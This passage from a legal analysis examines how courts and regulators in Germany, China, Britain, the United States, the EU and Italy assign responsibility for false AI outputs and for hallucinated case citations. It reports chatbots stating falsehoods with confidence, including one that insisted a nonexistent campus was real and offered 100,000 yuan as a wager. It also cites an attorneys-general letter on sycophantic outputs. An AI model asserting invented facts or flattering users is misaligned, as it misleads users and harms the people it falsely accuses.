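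People who call chatbot output "bullshit" similarly object that nobody stands behind it. The judges treated this as a reason to protect the output less, but they did not use the word "bullshit" or adopt a theory of how language models work.

Google said on June 12 that it would appeal. Foo (2026), in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, quotes its argument that the case concerns "specific and narrow errors" and not the basic way AI Overviews display web content. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* notes that Google did not explain how it distinguishes the two.

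A higher court could narrow the judgment by keeping only the reason about claims missing from the sources. Google would then be directly liable for invented connections but not for accurate summaries of pages that are false. The Munich judges went further. They held that even if some of the accusations came from customer reviews, Google had adopted them by rewording them.

### A different answer in Berlin

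Four days after the Munich ruling, another regional court seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in LG Berlin II (2026). A perfume company objected that Google's AI Overview and AI Mode, a chatbot built into the search engine, listed cheap imitations of the company's brands when users asked for "fragrance twins". The court refused an injunction, holding that a reasonably attentive user recognizes these texts as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create content of its own.

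The perfume company's case raised a different legal question because the company sued under trademark and unfair competition law, not over a false statement about itself. Under trademark law, Google would be liable only if it had used the brand names in its own commercial communication. The Berlin judges applied European case law under which a company that merely provides the technical means for others to use a trademark does not use it itself. A reader can therefore believe that Google wrote a summary without believing that it sells imitation perfume. The unfair competition claim failed because Google and a perfume seller are not competitors.

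The facts also differed, since the Berlin summaries reported comparisons found on other websites, while the Munich overviews contained connections that no website had made. The perfume company had also told the court that its case was not about a failure to act after a complaint.

The courts still disagree about which kind of control matters. The Munich judges held that only Google could influence the algorithms, while the Berlin judges held that Google had no decisive influence over the content, which depended on what other people had published. Both descriptions are accurate, because Google controls the system but does not choose each sentence. The courts also disagree about what users see. The Berlin judges thought the links made clear that the content came from elsewhere, and that users would understand this even without an explicit reference to the source.

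Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach, arguing that outputs depend on users' prompts and outside sources, and that broad liability would encourage companies to suppress too much. This argument is good when applied to summaries that are faithful to their sources, but weaker for the Munich overviews, because neither the user nor the sources supplied the false connection.

### Grok's post about Campact

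An earlier German order had treated a chatbot's post as its operator's statement. In August 2025, Grok's account on X replied to a user with a list of organizations that supposedly depended on government money. The list included Campact, a German campaign group, which denied receiving any. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* notes that the exchange was publicly visible on X, so Campact had no difficulty showing what others could read.

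In LG Hamburg (2025), the court ordered xAI to stop making a claim that Grok had posted. It held that xAI had at least adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on an account that xAI operated. It did not matter that an AI had written the post. If anything, the judges thought, users would give the post more weight because Grok described its statements as based on facts.

In its three-page order, the court treated the claim as false for the purpose of the proceedings, without investigating Campact's finances. Because the claim could damage Campact's reputation, xAI had to offer evidence that it was true, and it offered none. The court also did not need the Munich court's comparison between an output and its sources, because xAI was publishing on its own account.

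The order does not make Grok's posts evidence of what xAI has decided, because a company can be responsible for a sentence that nobody there thought or approved. Reporters treated the apology Grok generated in January 2026 as such evidence.

Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees the Munich and Hamburg decisions as converging with competition-law rulings from Frankfurt and Hamm. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could give lower courts some guidance. But Vetrugno leaves out the Berlin decision, so the courts look more united than they are.

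### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

In June 2025, a Chinese user surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university and received a description of a campus that did not exist. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that the campus was real and offered him 100,000 yuan, about $14,400, if it was wrong. After Liang showed it the admissions information from the university's website, the chatbot admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

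The court dismissed the claim in December 2025. Song and Wu (2026) report in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* ("China's first infringement suit over a generative AI 'hallucination'") that the court gave four reasons why the promise did not bind the company. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot make a promise or act as the company's agent or messenger. The company had not used the model to express its own intentions. Social and business customs did not yet give Liang good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise. The company had also never indicated that it would be bound by the model's output.

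The third reason is the most persuasive and also separates this case from Moffatt's. A customer can reasonably expect an airline's chatbot to know the airline's fares, but hardly anyone would expect a general-purpose chatbot to have authority to pay out 100,000 yuan in an argument about a campus. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* mentions a similar offer, in which an AI offered to sign a security guard's poetry for the same sum.

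Liang also claimed that the false information had harmed him, so the court had to decide whether he needed to prove fault. He would not have had to under product liability, but the court held that the chatbot was a service, not a product. It reasoned that a general-purpose chatbot has no specific use against which to check its quality, that its text is not normally dangerous in the legal sense, that the provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control the output, and that strict liability could hold back the industry.

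The argument about control is hard to reconcile with the Munich judgment, but the products differed. Google could check an overview against a few linked pages. A general-purpose chatbot can be asked about any subject, and the Hangzhou court thought current technology could not check every answer. The argument about industry rests on a policy choice, under which people harmed despite reasonable precautions bear the loss themselves.

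CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), written by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, sets out the duties the court imposed instead. A provider must strictly review content for material the law prohibits. It must tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, with specific warnings where someone's safety or property is at stake. It must also use the industry's standard methods for improving accuracy, with higher requirements in fields such as health care. The company had displayed its warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and next to the conversation. Song and Wu add that it used retrieval, which lets a model look up documents before answering.

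Liang would have lost anyway, because he offered no evidence that the answer had made him miss a chance to apply or spend money. The court also found that the answer had not affected his decision. He had disputed it during the same conversation.

The Hangzhou court called the case a "hallucination" dispute in its public notice, while the German courts that ruled against Google and xAI never used the word. This difference in wording does not explain the different results. Liang had no evidence of carelessness or loss, and would still have had none if the court had written that the chatbot lied about the campus.

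### Orders to stop and awards of damages

The German orders required no proof of fault, but they also gave the claimants no compensation.

| Case | Did the output count as the company's statement? | Was proof of fault required? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt, Canada | Yes, as part of the airline's website | Yes | $650.88 in damages |
| Campact, Hamburg | Yes, xAI adopted it on its account | No | Order to stop |
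| Liang, Hangzhou | Not as a binding promise | Yes, for the false information | Claim dismissed |
| Publishers, Munich | Yes, as Google's own statement | No | Order to stop |
| Perfume company, Berlin | No, under trademark law | Not discussed | Order refused |

The Munich court can fine Google up to €250,000 each time it breaches the order, or have its managers detained, but a fine would not go to the publishers. The court made the order even though Google's overviews had already changed and now distinguished the publisher from the dubious company. The judges said that the algorithms might produce the old accusations again, and that Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if they did.

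They also refused some requests. They would not forbid the claim that the publishers worked with a certain debt collector, because it was not damaging enough for Google to have to prove it, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. They also would not forbid an accusation that readers might infer but that neither overview contained. Google has to pay 80 percent of the costs.

To recover lost sales, the publishers would need a separate claim for damages, for which German law normally requires intent or negligence. Google's handling of the complaints in February would then matter a great deal.

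In Germany, Dr. Holt would have a good chance of getting a court order to stop the accusation. The statement that the medical board suspended Dr. Holt for fraud is a damaging claim of fact, so the company would have to show it was true. Dr. Holt should complain to the company first, since the Munich court left open whether Google had to check anything before receiving a complaint. To recover the lost income, Dr. Holt would still have to prove that someone was careless.

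It is less clear whom Dr. Holt should sue. Google built its AI and offered it to the public, so the Munich judges could rely on both facts. In Dr. Holt's case, the website's owner offers the assistant, but the developer has most of the influence over the algorithms. The Hamburg and Air Canada rulings point to the website's owner, because they depended on where the company presented the output, not on who built the model.

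### Treating the AI as the company's agent

Schneier and Sanders argue that a company that deploys an AI system should be as responsible for it as for a human agent. They start from an older distinction between carriers, such as telephone companies, which aren't liable for what callers say, and publishers, such as newspapers, which are liable for what they print. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for other people's posts. Schneier and Sanders argue that an AI Overview should be treated as a publisher, since it rewrites other people's words instead of passing them on.

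Their best argument is that if a firm is liable for the errors of its human writers and doctors but not for those of its software, it has an incentive to replace the people to escape liability. They accept that liability for software errors may make some AI lawyers and doctors unprofitable, but see no reason for the law to accommodate systems that cannot be trusted.

The Munich judgment supports them less directly than they imply. They quote its description of AI search as "above all an expression of Google's business activities" to explain why Google was liable, but the court used that passage to explain why Google's free speech interest counted for less. The court attributed the overviews to Google because Google had influence over the system and the overviews made claims that were not in the sources.

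Treating AI as an agent would stop companies from disowning its outputs, but it would not make them liable for every false one. A business is generally bound by an employee's promise only if the employee had authority to make it or appeared to, so Liang might have lost even if a human assistant had made the promise. Similarly, a doctor who gives wrong advice is liable for malpractice only if the advice fell below a professional standard. Courts can also hold a company responsible for its chatbot's statements without treating the chatbot as an agent. Rivers held Air Canada responsible by treating the chatbot as part of its website, which avoids the problem that an AI system is not a legal person.

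Google replies that its overviews are overwhelmingly accurate and reflect what is already on the web. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the startup Oumi that found 91 percent of answers correct. Schneier and Sanders use an error rate of about 10 percent to calculate that Google produces 16,000 false summaries a second. This estimate is too high because it assumes that every search displays an overview, but the true number is still very large. High average accuracy also doesn't help people like the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, who is suing in Ontario because a Google summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

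Oumi also found that the linked sources did not support 56 percent of the correct answers. This weakens Google's argument that users can check the links. But it also means that about half of all answers were correct even though their links didn't support them. The Munich judges' proposed comparison might lead Google to withhold every statement that its sources don't confirm, which would remove many true ones. Google could limit this loss by applying the check only to accusations against named people and companies.

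Chatbots are a harder problem. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) points out that Google could remove AI Overviews in Germany and still have a search engine, whereas a chatbot company has nothing to offer without generated answers and might leave the country. The Munich judges' reasoning is also harder to apply to a chatbot that answers from its training alone, because there are no linked pages to compare with the answer. If its developer made it withhold every accusation it couldn't source, patients would also miss some true warnings, such as those about doctors a medical board had suspended.

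## Invented case citations and the responsibility of lawyers

The judges in Munich and Hamburg first had to decide whether an AI system's output was the company's own statement. In a court filing, the signature settles that question, because a lawyer who signs a brief presents every citation in it as their own, wherever it came from. Judges in these cases can therefore use the word "hallucination" to explain how a nonexistent decision got into a brief without excusing the person who filed it.

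### From *Mata* to *Ayinde*

In 2023, two New York lawyers defended a client's injury claim against the airline Avianca by citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Charlotin's database of rulings on such filings, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records that the lawyers stood by the decisions when challenged and filed supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also generated. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel found that they had acted in bad faith. He imposed a single $5,000 penalty on them and their firm, and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge named as an author of an invented opinion.

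Castel attached one of the invented opinions to his ruling as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main American legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, at first included the opinion's full text, with links to other fake cases. They removed the text within days.

The leading English decision is *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), in which the High Court considered two cases together. In the first, Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, had cited five nonexistent decisions on behalf of a man seeking temporary housing. When the council's solicitor couldn't find them, Forey drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". Mr Justice Ritchie ordered Forey and the law centre that had hired her to pay the council £2,000 each. Forey denied using AI, and Ritchie could not determine whether she had, but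 he found that she had put the cases in "not caring whether they existed or not".

That is very close to Frankfurt's definition of bullshit, applied to a person. English law treats lying and bullshit differently from honest error here, because a lawyer who gives a court false material is in contempt only if they knew it was false or had no honest belief that it was true, so carelessness is not enough. The two High Court judges who reviewed the case thought that Forey had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and then untruthfully denied it, and that either would be contempt. They referred her to her regulator but did not start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and her supervisors might also have been at fault.

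In the second case, a claim for £89.4 million, a solicitor had relied on legal research his client had done with AI tools. Eighteen of the 45 cases cited did not exist, and one invented decision was attributed to the judge who was reading the papers. The High Court took this as a sign that the solicitor hadn't known the cases were invented, since such a deception could never have worked. He was not in contempt, but the court referred him to his regulator too.

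The judges held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as official databases of judgments. They compared this duty to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work or for information from an internet search. They also expected heads of chambers and managing partners to make sure their colleagues comply.

### Two American appeals in 2026

In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), a federal appeals court fined the lawyer Heather Hersh $2,500. Her brief contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements, and she had not checked it. She first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and didn't mention AI. When the judges asked her directly, she admitted using it but said it had only helped organize her arguments. The judges didn't believe her, and Elrod wrote for the court that they would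 probably have imposed a lesser sanction if she had been more forthcoming.

Elrod also traced AI systems' inventions to their training and structure, citing OpenAI's online summary of the research by Kalai and colleagues, and wrote that the problem has "no end in sight". The same summary rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable. She then turned to lawyers rather than the companies that do the training, concluding that because the risk is now so well known, no lawyer can plead ignorance of it.

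Three weeks later, another federal appeals court imposed a much heavier penalty on two Tennessee lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, whose briefs in three related appeals contained more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact. The judges ordered them to say whether they had used AI and how they had checked the citations. The lawyers replied that the order was void because a clerk had signed it. Bush (2026), in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, ordered each lawyer to pay $15,000 and the two jointly to pay their opponents' reasonable legal fees and double costs.

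LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that the court never expressly found that AI had produced the citations. It didn't need to, because the rule it applied forbids any citation that a lawyer has not personally read and verified, whether it came from AI or "any other source". Ritchie had likewise ordered Forey to pay without establishing where her cases came from. A court can therefore punish a lawyer for an invented citation without deciding whether a machine made an error.

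### What the database counts

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, had identified 2,334 cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings by November 23, 2026. He includes a case if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is normally not enough, though he makes some exceptions at his discretion. Most of the cases involve fake citations, but some involve other AI-generated material.

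The total doesn't measure how often lawyers file false citations, because nobody knows how many filings contain undetected ones or how many lawyers used AI without a problem. UNC Law Library notes that the cases on record are those in which someone got caught and the court reported it. Charlotin's coverage is also best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. He thinks the number of cases is not very large, all things considered.

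His figures for 2026 fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter stood at 117 after nearly eight weeks, on pace for about 200. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models for the decline. However, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found that the rate of invented citations had not fallen consistently across OpenAI's GPT models, and *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a finding that GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, so newer models may well have improved. The figures may also have fallen because courts are missing more of the errors. Elrod noted that false quotations from real cases are now common, and these are harder to spot than invented cases.

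Most of the people who file false citations are not lawyers. In June 2026, about 60 percent of Charlotin's American cases involved people representing themselves. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally puts the British share at 64 percent, with lawyers at 18 percent and the rest mixed or unclear. People without lawyers don't have a lawyer's professional duties, but courts can still order them to pay the costs they cause. Judges also make this mistake. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports that Charlotin had recorded 16 of them by April 2026.

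Lee's collection includes suspected and disputed cases, and he warns that an entry does not prove that anyone used AI, acted dishonestly or committed misconduct. The word "hallucination" in his title therefore covers some citations that a person may have invented or copied.

### The words judges choose

Judges who write "hallucination" often present it as other people's term. Elrod wrote that such fabrications "have been dubbed 'hallucinations'", and a judge in Ontario had used almost the same phrase in 2025. In *Ayinde*, the High Court itself wrote "fake", "false" and "fictitious", and "hallucination" appears only in passages it quotes. The judges do not explain their choice of words in any of these opinions.

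Bush used "fake citation" only for clear cases and left out typing errors and sloppy references, which made his count conservative. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that "hallucination" should cover more than invented cases. A brief that cites a real decision from the wrong jurisdiction, or one that doesn't support the point, can mislead the court just as badly, but "fake" and "fictitious" don't describe that error well.

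Either a machine or a person can be said to have "fabricated" a citation. Headlines about "AI-fabricated" citations attribute the fabrication to the machine, but the Ontario judge wrote that lawyers have a duty "not to fabricate case precedents". Westlaw and Lexis avoid this ambiguity by attaching warnings about "unverified" and "unverifiable" citations to the rulings that discuss them. "Unverified" is the better guide to responsibility because it draws attention to somebody's failure to check the citation.

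In a passage quoted by Thomson Reuters, a company that sells legal AI tools, an American judge concluded that an AI program had hallucinated citations "in an effort to meet" the outcome the defendant wanted. This wording attributes a human-like goal to the program, but the court still ruled against the defendant, who was representing herself. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* (2026) quotes a federal appeals judge who included "citing A.I.-hallucinated cases" in a list of sanctionable conduct. The judge attributed the hallucination to the AI but still treated citing the cases as the offense.

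The table compares the judges' words with the penalties. It includes a fifth case, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, in which a New York judge lost patience with a lawyer who kept filing false citations (National Law Review, *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation*, 2026).

| Case | Words for the citations | What the lawyers did | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
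| *Mata* | Fake, bogus | Stood by the cases and filed invented copies | $5,000, shared |
| *Ayinde* (Forey) | Fake, false | Gave explanations the judges rejected | £2,000 each for barrister and law centre, and referral to regulators |
| *Fletcher* | Hallucinated, fabricated | Gave misleading answers about using AI | $2,500 |
| *Whiting* | Fake | Refused to answer, after earlier discipline | $15,000 each, plus fees and double costs |
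| *Flycatcher* | False | Repeated the conduct | Sanctions that ended the case |

Among the American cases, the word "hallucinated" appears in the one with the smallest fine, but five decisions are too few to establish a pattern. One counterexample is a Florida case in which an appeals court fined a lawyer and referred them to the state bar after finding at least 46 hallucinations in their filings, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

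The judges' own reasons are better evidence. The High Court listed factors that affect its response, including whether the lawyer gave an immediate, full and truthful explanation. Bush justified the $15,000 fines by the number of appeals, the lawyers' disciplinary records, their defiance, and the failure of smaller fines to deter others. In a Delaware case reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two of them. The third had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

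Someone could test this by coding several hundred of Charlotin's cases for the judge's words, the number of false citations, the lawyer's candor and record, and the date. The date matters because penalties have risen. An earlier New York order, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, put the usual penalty at $1,500 to $5,000. Even a strong correlation between words and penalties would be hard to interpret, because a judge may write "fabricated" after already deciding that the lawyer was dishonest.

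### What professional guidance requires

Professional bodies describe the problem in different terms but impose much the same duty. England's Solicitors Regulation Authority defined hallucination in 2023 as a system producing "highly plausible but incorrect results". The Bar Council, which represents barristers, warned in 2024 of "convincing but false content". It added that a barrister who misleads a court inadvertently is still incompetent and grossly negligent. The April 2025 version of the guidance for judges in England and Wales, which the High Court quoted, lists the errors to look for, such as made-up cases and quotations, and makes all legal representatives responsible for the accuracy of what they put before a court.

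In the United States, the main national guidance is the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512. According to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, it requires lawyers to be aware of the risks of generative AI, verify all outputs and supervise how others use the tools. The Washington State Bar Association's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) bases a similar duty on ordinary competence, which includes understanding the technology a lawyer uses.

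American courts disagree about whether they need new rules. Elrod's court considered making lawyers certify either that they had not used AI or that a person had checked its text, but dropped the idea because existing rules already required accurate filings. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. The Florida rule doesn't need to define "hallucination" because it applies to any false citation, whatever caused the error.

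The High Court may have been too dismissive of a British tax tribunal's suggestion that people ask an AI tool not to answer if it isn't sure. The court doubted that this would materially reduce the risk, but a similar instruction removed most of the confabulations in the trivia tests by Kim and colleagues. A lawyer who follows the tribunal's advice still has to read the cases.

### Whether the toolmaker should also pay

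One objection to these rulings is that they don't hold the company that made the AI tool responsible. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that lawyers in the early cases often protested that they didn't know AI could invent cases, or had thought it worked like a legal database. The paper argues that false outputs are a foreseeable engineering risk, not a random glitch. If so, both the lawyer and the developer should have expected errors.

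Courts reply that a lawyer must verify every citation, whatever its source. That is a good reason to hold the lawyer responsible, but it doesn't excuse the developer, since two parties can be at fault for the same loss. The courts' focus on lawyers is better explained by the scope of a sanctions hearing, which concerns the conduct of people in the case. Mock jurors could divide blame among a company, a user and an AI, but Elrod was deciding only whether to discipline Hersh, so her order doesn't establish that the makers of AI tools did nothing wrong.

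Judges have been willing to extend the duty to check citations to a lawyer's colleagues and opponents. The ABA Journal reports that a California court sanctioned a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations but refused to award fees to the other side, whose lawyers had not alerted the court to them. The High Court wanted regulators to look at Forey's supervisors.

No maker of an AI tool paid any of the penalties described here, and where clients got money back, their lawyers offered it. In *Berry v. Stewart*, a Kansas case in Charlotin's database, the lawyer pledged to reimburse both his own client and the other side.

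Suppose Dr. Holt's lawyer filed invented precedents and the judge threw out the libel claim because of them. Dr. Holt could sue the lawyer for professional negligence. The lawyer might then want the toolmaker to share the cost, but the toolmaker would answer that reading the cases was the lawyer's job. It could also rely on any warnings it had displayed, as OpenAI did against Walters.

The lawyer would have a stronger argument against the vendor if the tool was a paid product for legal research. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which such products hallucinated in 17 to 33 percent of their answers, even though they look up documents before answering. A company that sells lawyers a tool for finding law can hardly call that use unforeseeable. But lawyers still have a duty to read what even a reputable database returns, and those who skip this check will struggle to shift the whole loss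 to the vendor. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

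## What regulators and legislators write, and whom their texts make responsible

A judge can fine a lawyer for an invented citation without defining "hallucination", because the lawyer had a duty to read the case regardless of what caused the error. Officials who write rules for a whole industry need to be more exact. Since 2024 they have written about "confabulation", "hallucinations", "delusional outputs", "accuracy" and "truthful outputs", and they don't always mean the same thing by the same word. The word usually matters less than what a company must do and whom that duty protects. Most of these texts protect people who use or buy AI systems, and few give much protection to Dr. Holt, who never used the assistant.

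### NIST's definition of "confabulation"

The US standards agency NIST chose the word "confabulation" in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide to the risks of generative AI. It defines the word as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users. The term also covers output that strays from the prompt or contradicts the system's earlier output in the same conversation.

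NIST's definition of "confabulation" is broader than the ones researchers use. Kim and colleagues use the word only for errors that persist however the question is reworded, and Farquhar and colleagues only for errors that appear some of the time. NIST's definition includes both kinds if the system presents the error confidently. A company that reports a "confabulation rate" would therefore have to explain whose definition it used.

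NIST calls confabulations "a natural result of the way generative models are designed", since the models reproduce statistical patterns in their training data. In a lawsuit, a developer could quote this to argue that errors are normal, and Dr. Holt's lawyers could quote it to argue that the developer's design caused the error.

The guide imposes no duty on anyone. Companies were free to ignore it even before January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order under which NIST wrote it. But under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that discovers through an internal review that it violated the law has a defense if it substantially complies with the guide. The law covers conduct such as intentional discrimination and encouraging self-harm, so it would make no difference to Dr. Holt.

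### Accuracy in European law

The EU's AI Act doesn't use the word "hallucination". Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", but the Act sets no figure. The system's instructions must state its level of accuracy and how the company measured it. These duties fall on the provider, meaning the company that develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name.

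"High-risk" refers to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to AI in certain regulated products. An assistant that helps people find a doctor probably isn't on the list, so Dr. Holt could not rely on Article 15. Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months.

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties, including giving companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. In Dr. Holt's case, the developer would have to explain the model's limitations to the website's owner. That would help show which company was careless, because an owner who had received a clear explanation could hardly claim to be surprised by a false output.

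Developers can voluntarily follow the code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. It lists the tendency to "hallucinate", in quotation marks, among the traits that developers should consider when they assess systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. A developer that signs the code doesn't promise that any particular answer is true, and a single false accusation against a doctor is not a systemic risk.

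The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is older and much more useful to someone in Dr. Holt's position. Article 5 requires that personal data be accurate and that the controller take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. The controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data. In Dr. Holt's case that could be the website's owner, the developer or both, but not a patient who asks a question for private purposes.

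The Austrian privacy group noyb has used this principle against OpenAI twice. In April 2024 it complained to Austria's regulator on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date but could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, which would also block all other information about them.

The second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a much more damaging falsehood. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had been convicted of murdering two of his children. The answer also included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. noyb asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, and to fine the company.

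noyb used "hallucinations" in the headline of its announcement, but its legal argument doesn't depend on the word. It has to show only that OpenAI processed data about an identifiable person, that the data was inaccurate, and that OpenAI didn't do what the law requires about it. It does not have to show whether ChatGPT lied, guessed or had a belief at all.

OpenAI's best reply may be about purpose, because the GDPR judges accuracy in light of the purpose for which a company processes the data. Applying the same principle, the UK's data protection regulator says that a model that helps game designers invent storylines need not be accurate, but one that summarizes customers' complaints must be. People use general-purpose chatbots for both kinds of task. The owner of a website for finding doctors would find it harder to argue that its assistant was not meant to give facts about doctors.

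Disclaimers also protect AI companies less under European data protection law than under American libel law. In its May 2024 report on ChatGPT, a taskforce of European data protection regulators accepted that warnings about unreliable output help users, but concluded that they are not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. Judge Cason, by contrast, treated OpenAI's warnings as one reason Walters had not been defamed.

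The GDPR also gives people a right to compensation for financial and other harm caused by a breach of its rules, and a controller avoids liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible. If Dr. Holt practiced in the EU and could show a breach and a loss, the company would have to prove that it was not responsible. That is a considerable advantage over an ordinary negligence claim, in which Dr. Holt would have to identify the careless decision. But the GDPR protects only human beings, so a company such as Wolf River Electric could not use it.

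### Texas and an advertised hallucination rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that drafts summaries of patients' records. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 percent (1 in 100,000). According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, at least four major Texas hospitals used the software, and the company said it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries.

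The Texas attorney general considered the advertised rates "likely inaccurate" and a possible breach of the state's consumer protection law. The two sides settled in September 2024. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* quotes the case's definition of hallucination as a generative AI product "creating an output that is incorrect or misleading". Under this definition, a summary could contain a hallucination even if every sentence in it was true, for example if it listed a patient's medicines but left out the most important one.

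A rate like this depends on what the company counts. If it means 1 severe error per 100,000 summaries, 5.4 million summaries would contain about 54. If it means 1 per 100,000 statements, and each summary contains 50 statements, they would contain about 2,700. The rate would also fall if the company reclassified some severe errors as milder. Such a low rate is expensive to check, because reviewers would have to examine about 300,000 randomly chosen items and find no severe errors to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000.

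Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* explains that the settlement requires Pieces to disclose clearly in its advertising how it defines its metrics. According to Kelley Drye, the company can instead have an outside auditor substantiate the metrics.

Pieces denied wrongdoing. It told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces can ask the state to end it after one. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes that the statute allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but Pieces paid nothing.

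The word "hallucination" had legal consequences in this case because the company had used it in an advertisement next to a number. The term "error rate" would have led to the same dispute. Under the settlement, Pieces is responsible only for how it describes its product to buyers. A patient harmed by a false summary would have to sue the hospital or Pieces under some other law.

### Italy and DeepSeek's warnings

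In April 2025, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek for not telling users enough about the risk of "allucinazioni". The authority described the word as technical jargon and defined it as output containing inaccurate, misleading or invented information (Italian Competition Authority, 2025).

DeepSeek already displayed a notice, "Generated by AI, for reference only", but it was in English even for people writing in Italian. The company promised a permanent notice in Italian that tells users to always check the answers because they may contain "inesattezze" (inaccuracies). The notice doesn't use the word "hallucinations", although the case was about them. This was sensible, because users can follow an instruction to check the answers without knowing what a hallucination is. The notice links to the full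 terms of use, which discuss hallucinations in more detail. DeepSeek also agreed to translate these terms.

The notice also appears on the registration page, and DeepSeek promised to include another in answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance.

DeepSeek argued that no developer in the world had found a way to eliminate hallucinations. The authority agreed that current technology could not remove them entirely, but still made the company's promise to reduce them binding. DeepSeek must filter its training data, train the model further on specialized questions and answers, and give it access to current, authoritative sources. The promise contains no target, so the authority will find it much easier to check the notices than to check whether hallucinations have decreased.

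The authority closed the case in December 2025 without finding that DeepSeek had broken the law. If DeepSeek breaks its promises, the authority can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million. By April 2026 the authority had closed two similar cases (Italian Competition Authority, 2026). One involved Mistral, a French developer, and the other involved NOVA AI, a service that provides access to several companies' chatbots. The duty to warn users can therefore reach a deployer that did not build the model.

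The label "search engine" did matter, because it affected which Italian regulator would handle the case. The communications authority argued that DeepSeek worked as a search engine and so fell under the EU's law on digital services, which that authority enforces. To test this, the competition authority typed "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into both Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek's chatbot replied that it was well and asked how the user was. The competition authority concluded that a chatbot is not simply a search engine, and kept the case.

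Better warnings would help patients who ask about Dr. Holt, but they could weaken Dr. Holt's case in court. In the United States, a company could cite a warning that a consumer regulator required as evidence that no reasonable reader would have believed the accusation.

### The attorneys general and "delusional" outputs

In December 2025, American state officials introduced another psychiatric word, "delusional". The Attorneys General (2025) wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, to demand action against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Sycophantic outputs flatter users or agree with them too readily. A footnote in the letter defines a delusional output as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user", and includes anthropomorphic outputs, such as a chatbot's claim to be a real person. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition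 of 42 Attorneys General* lists the officials who led and signed the letter.

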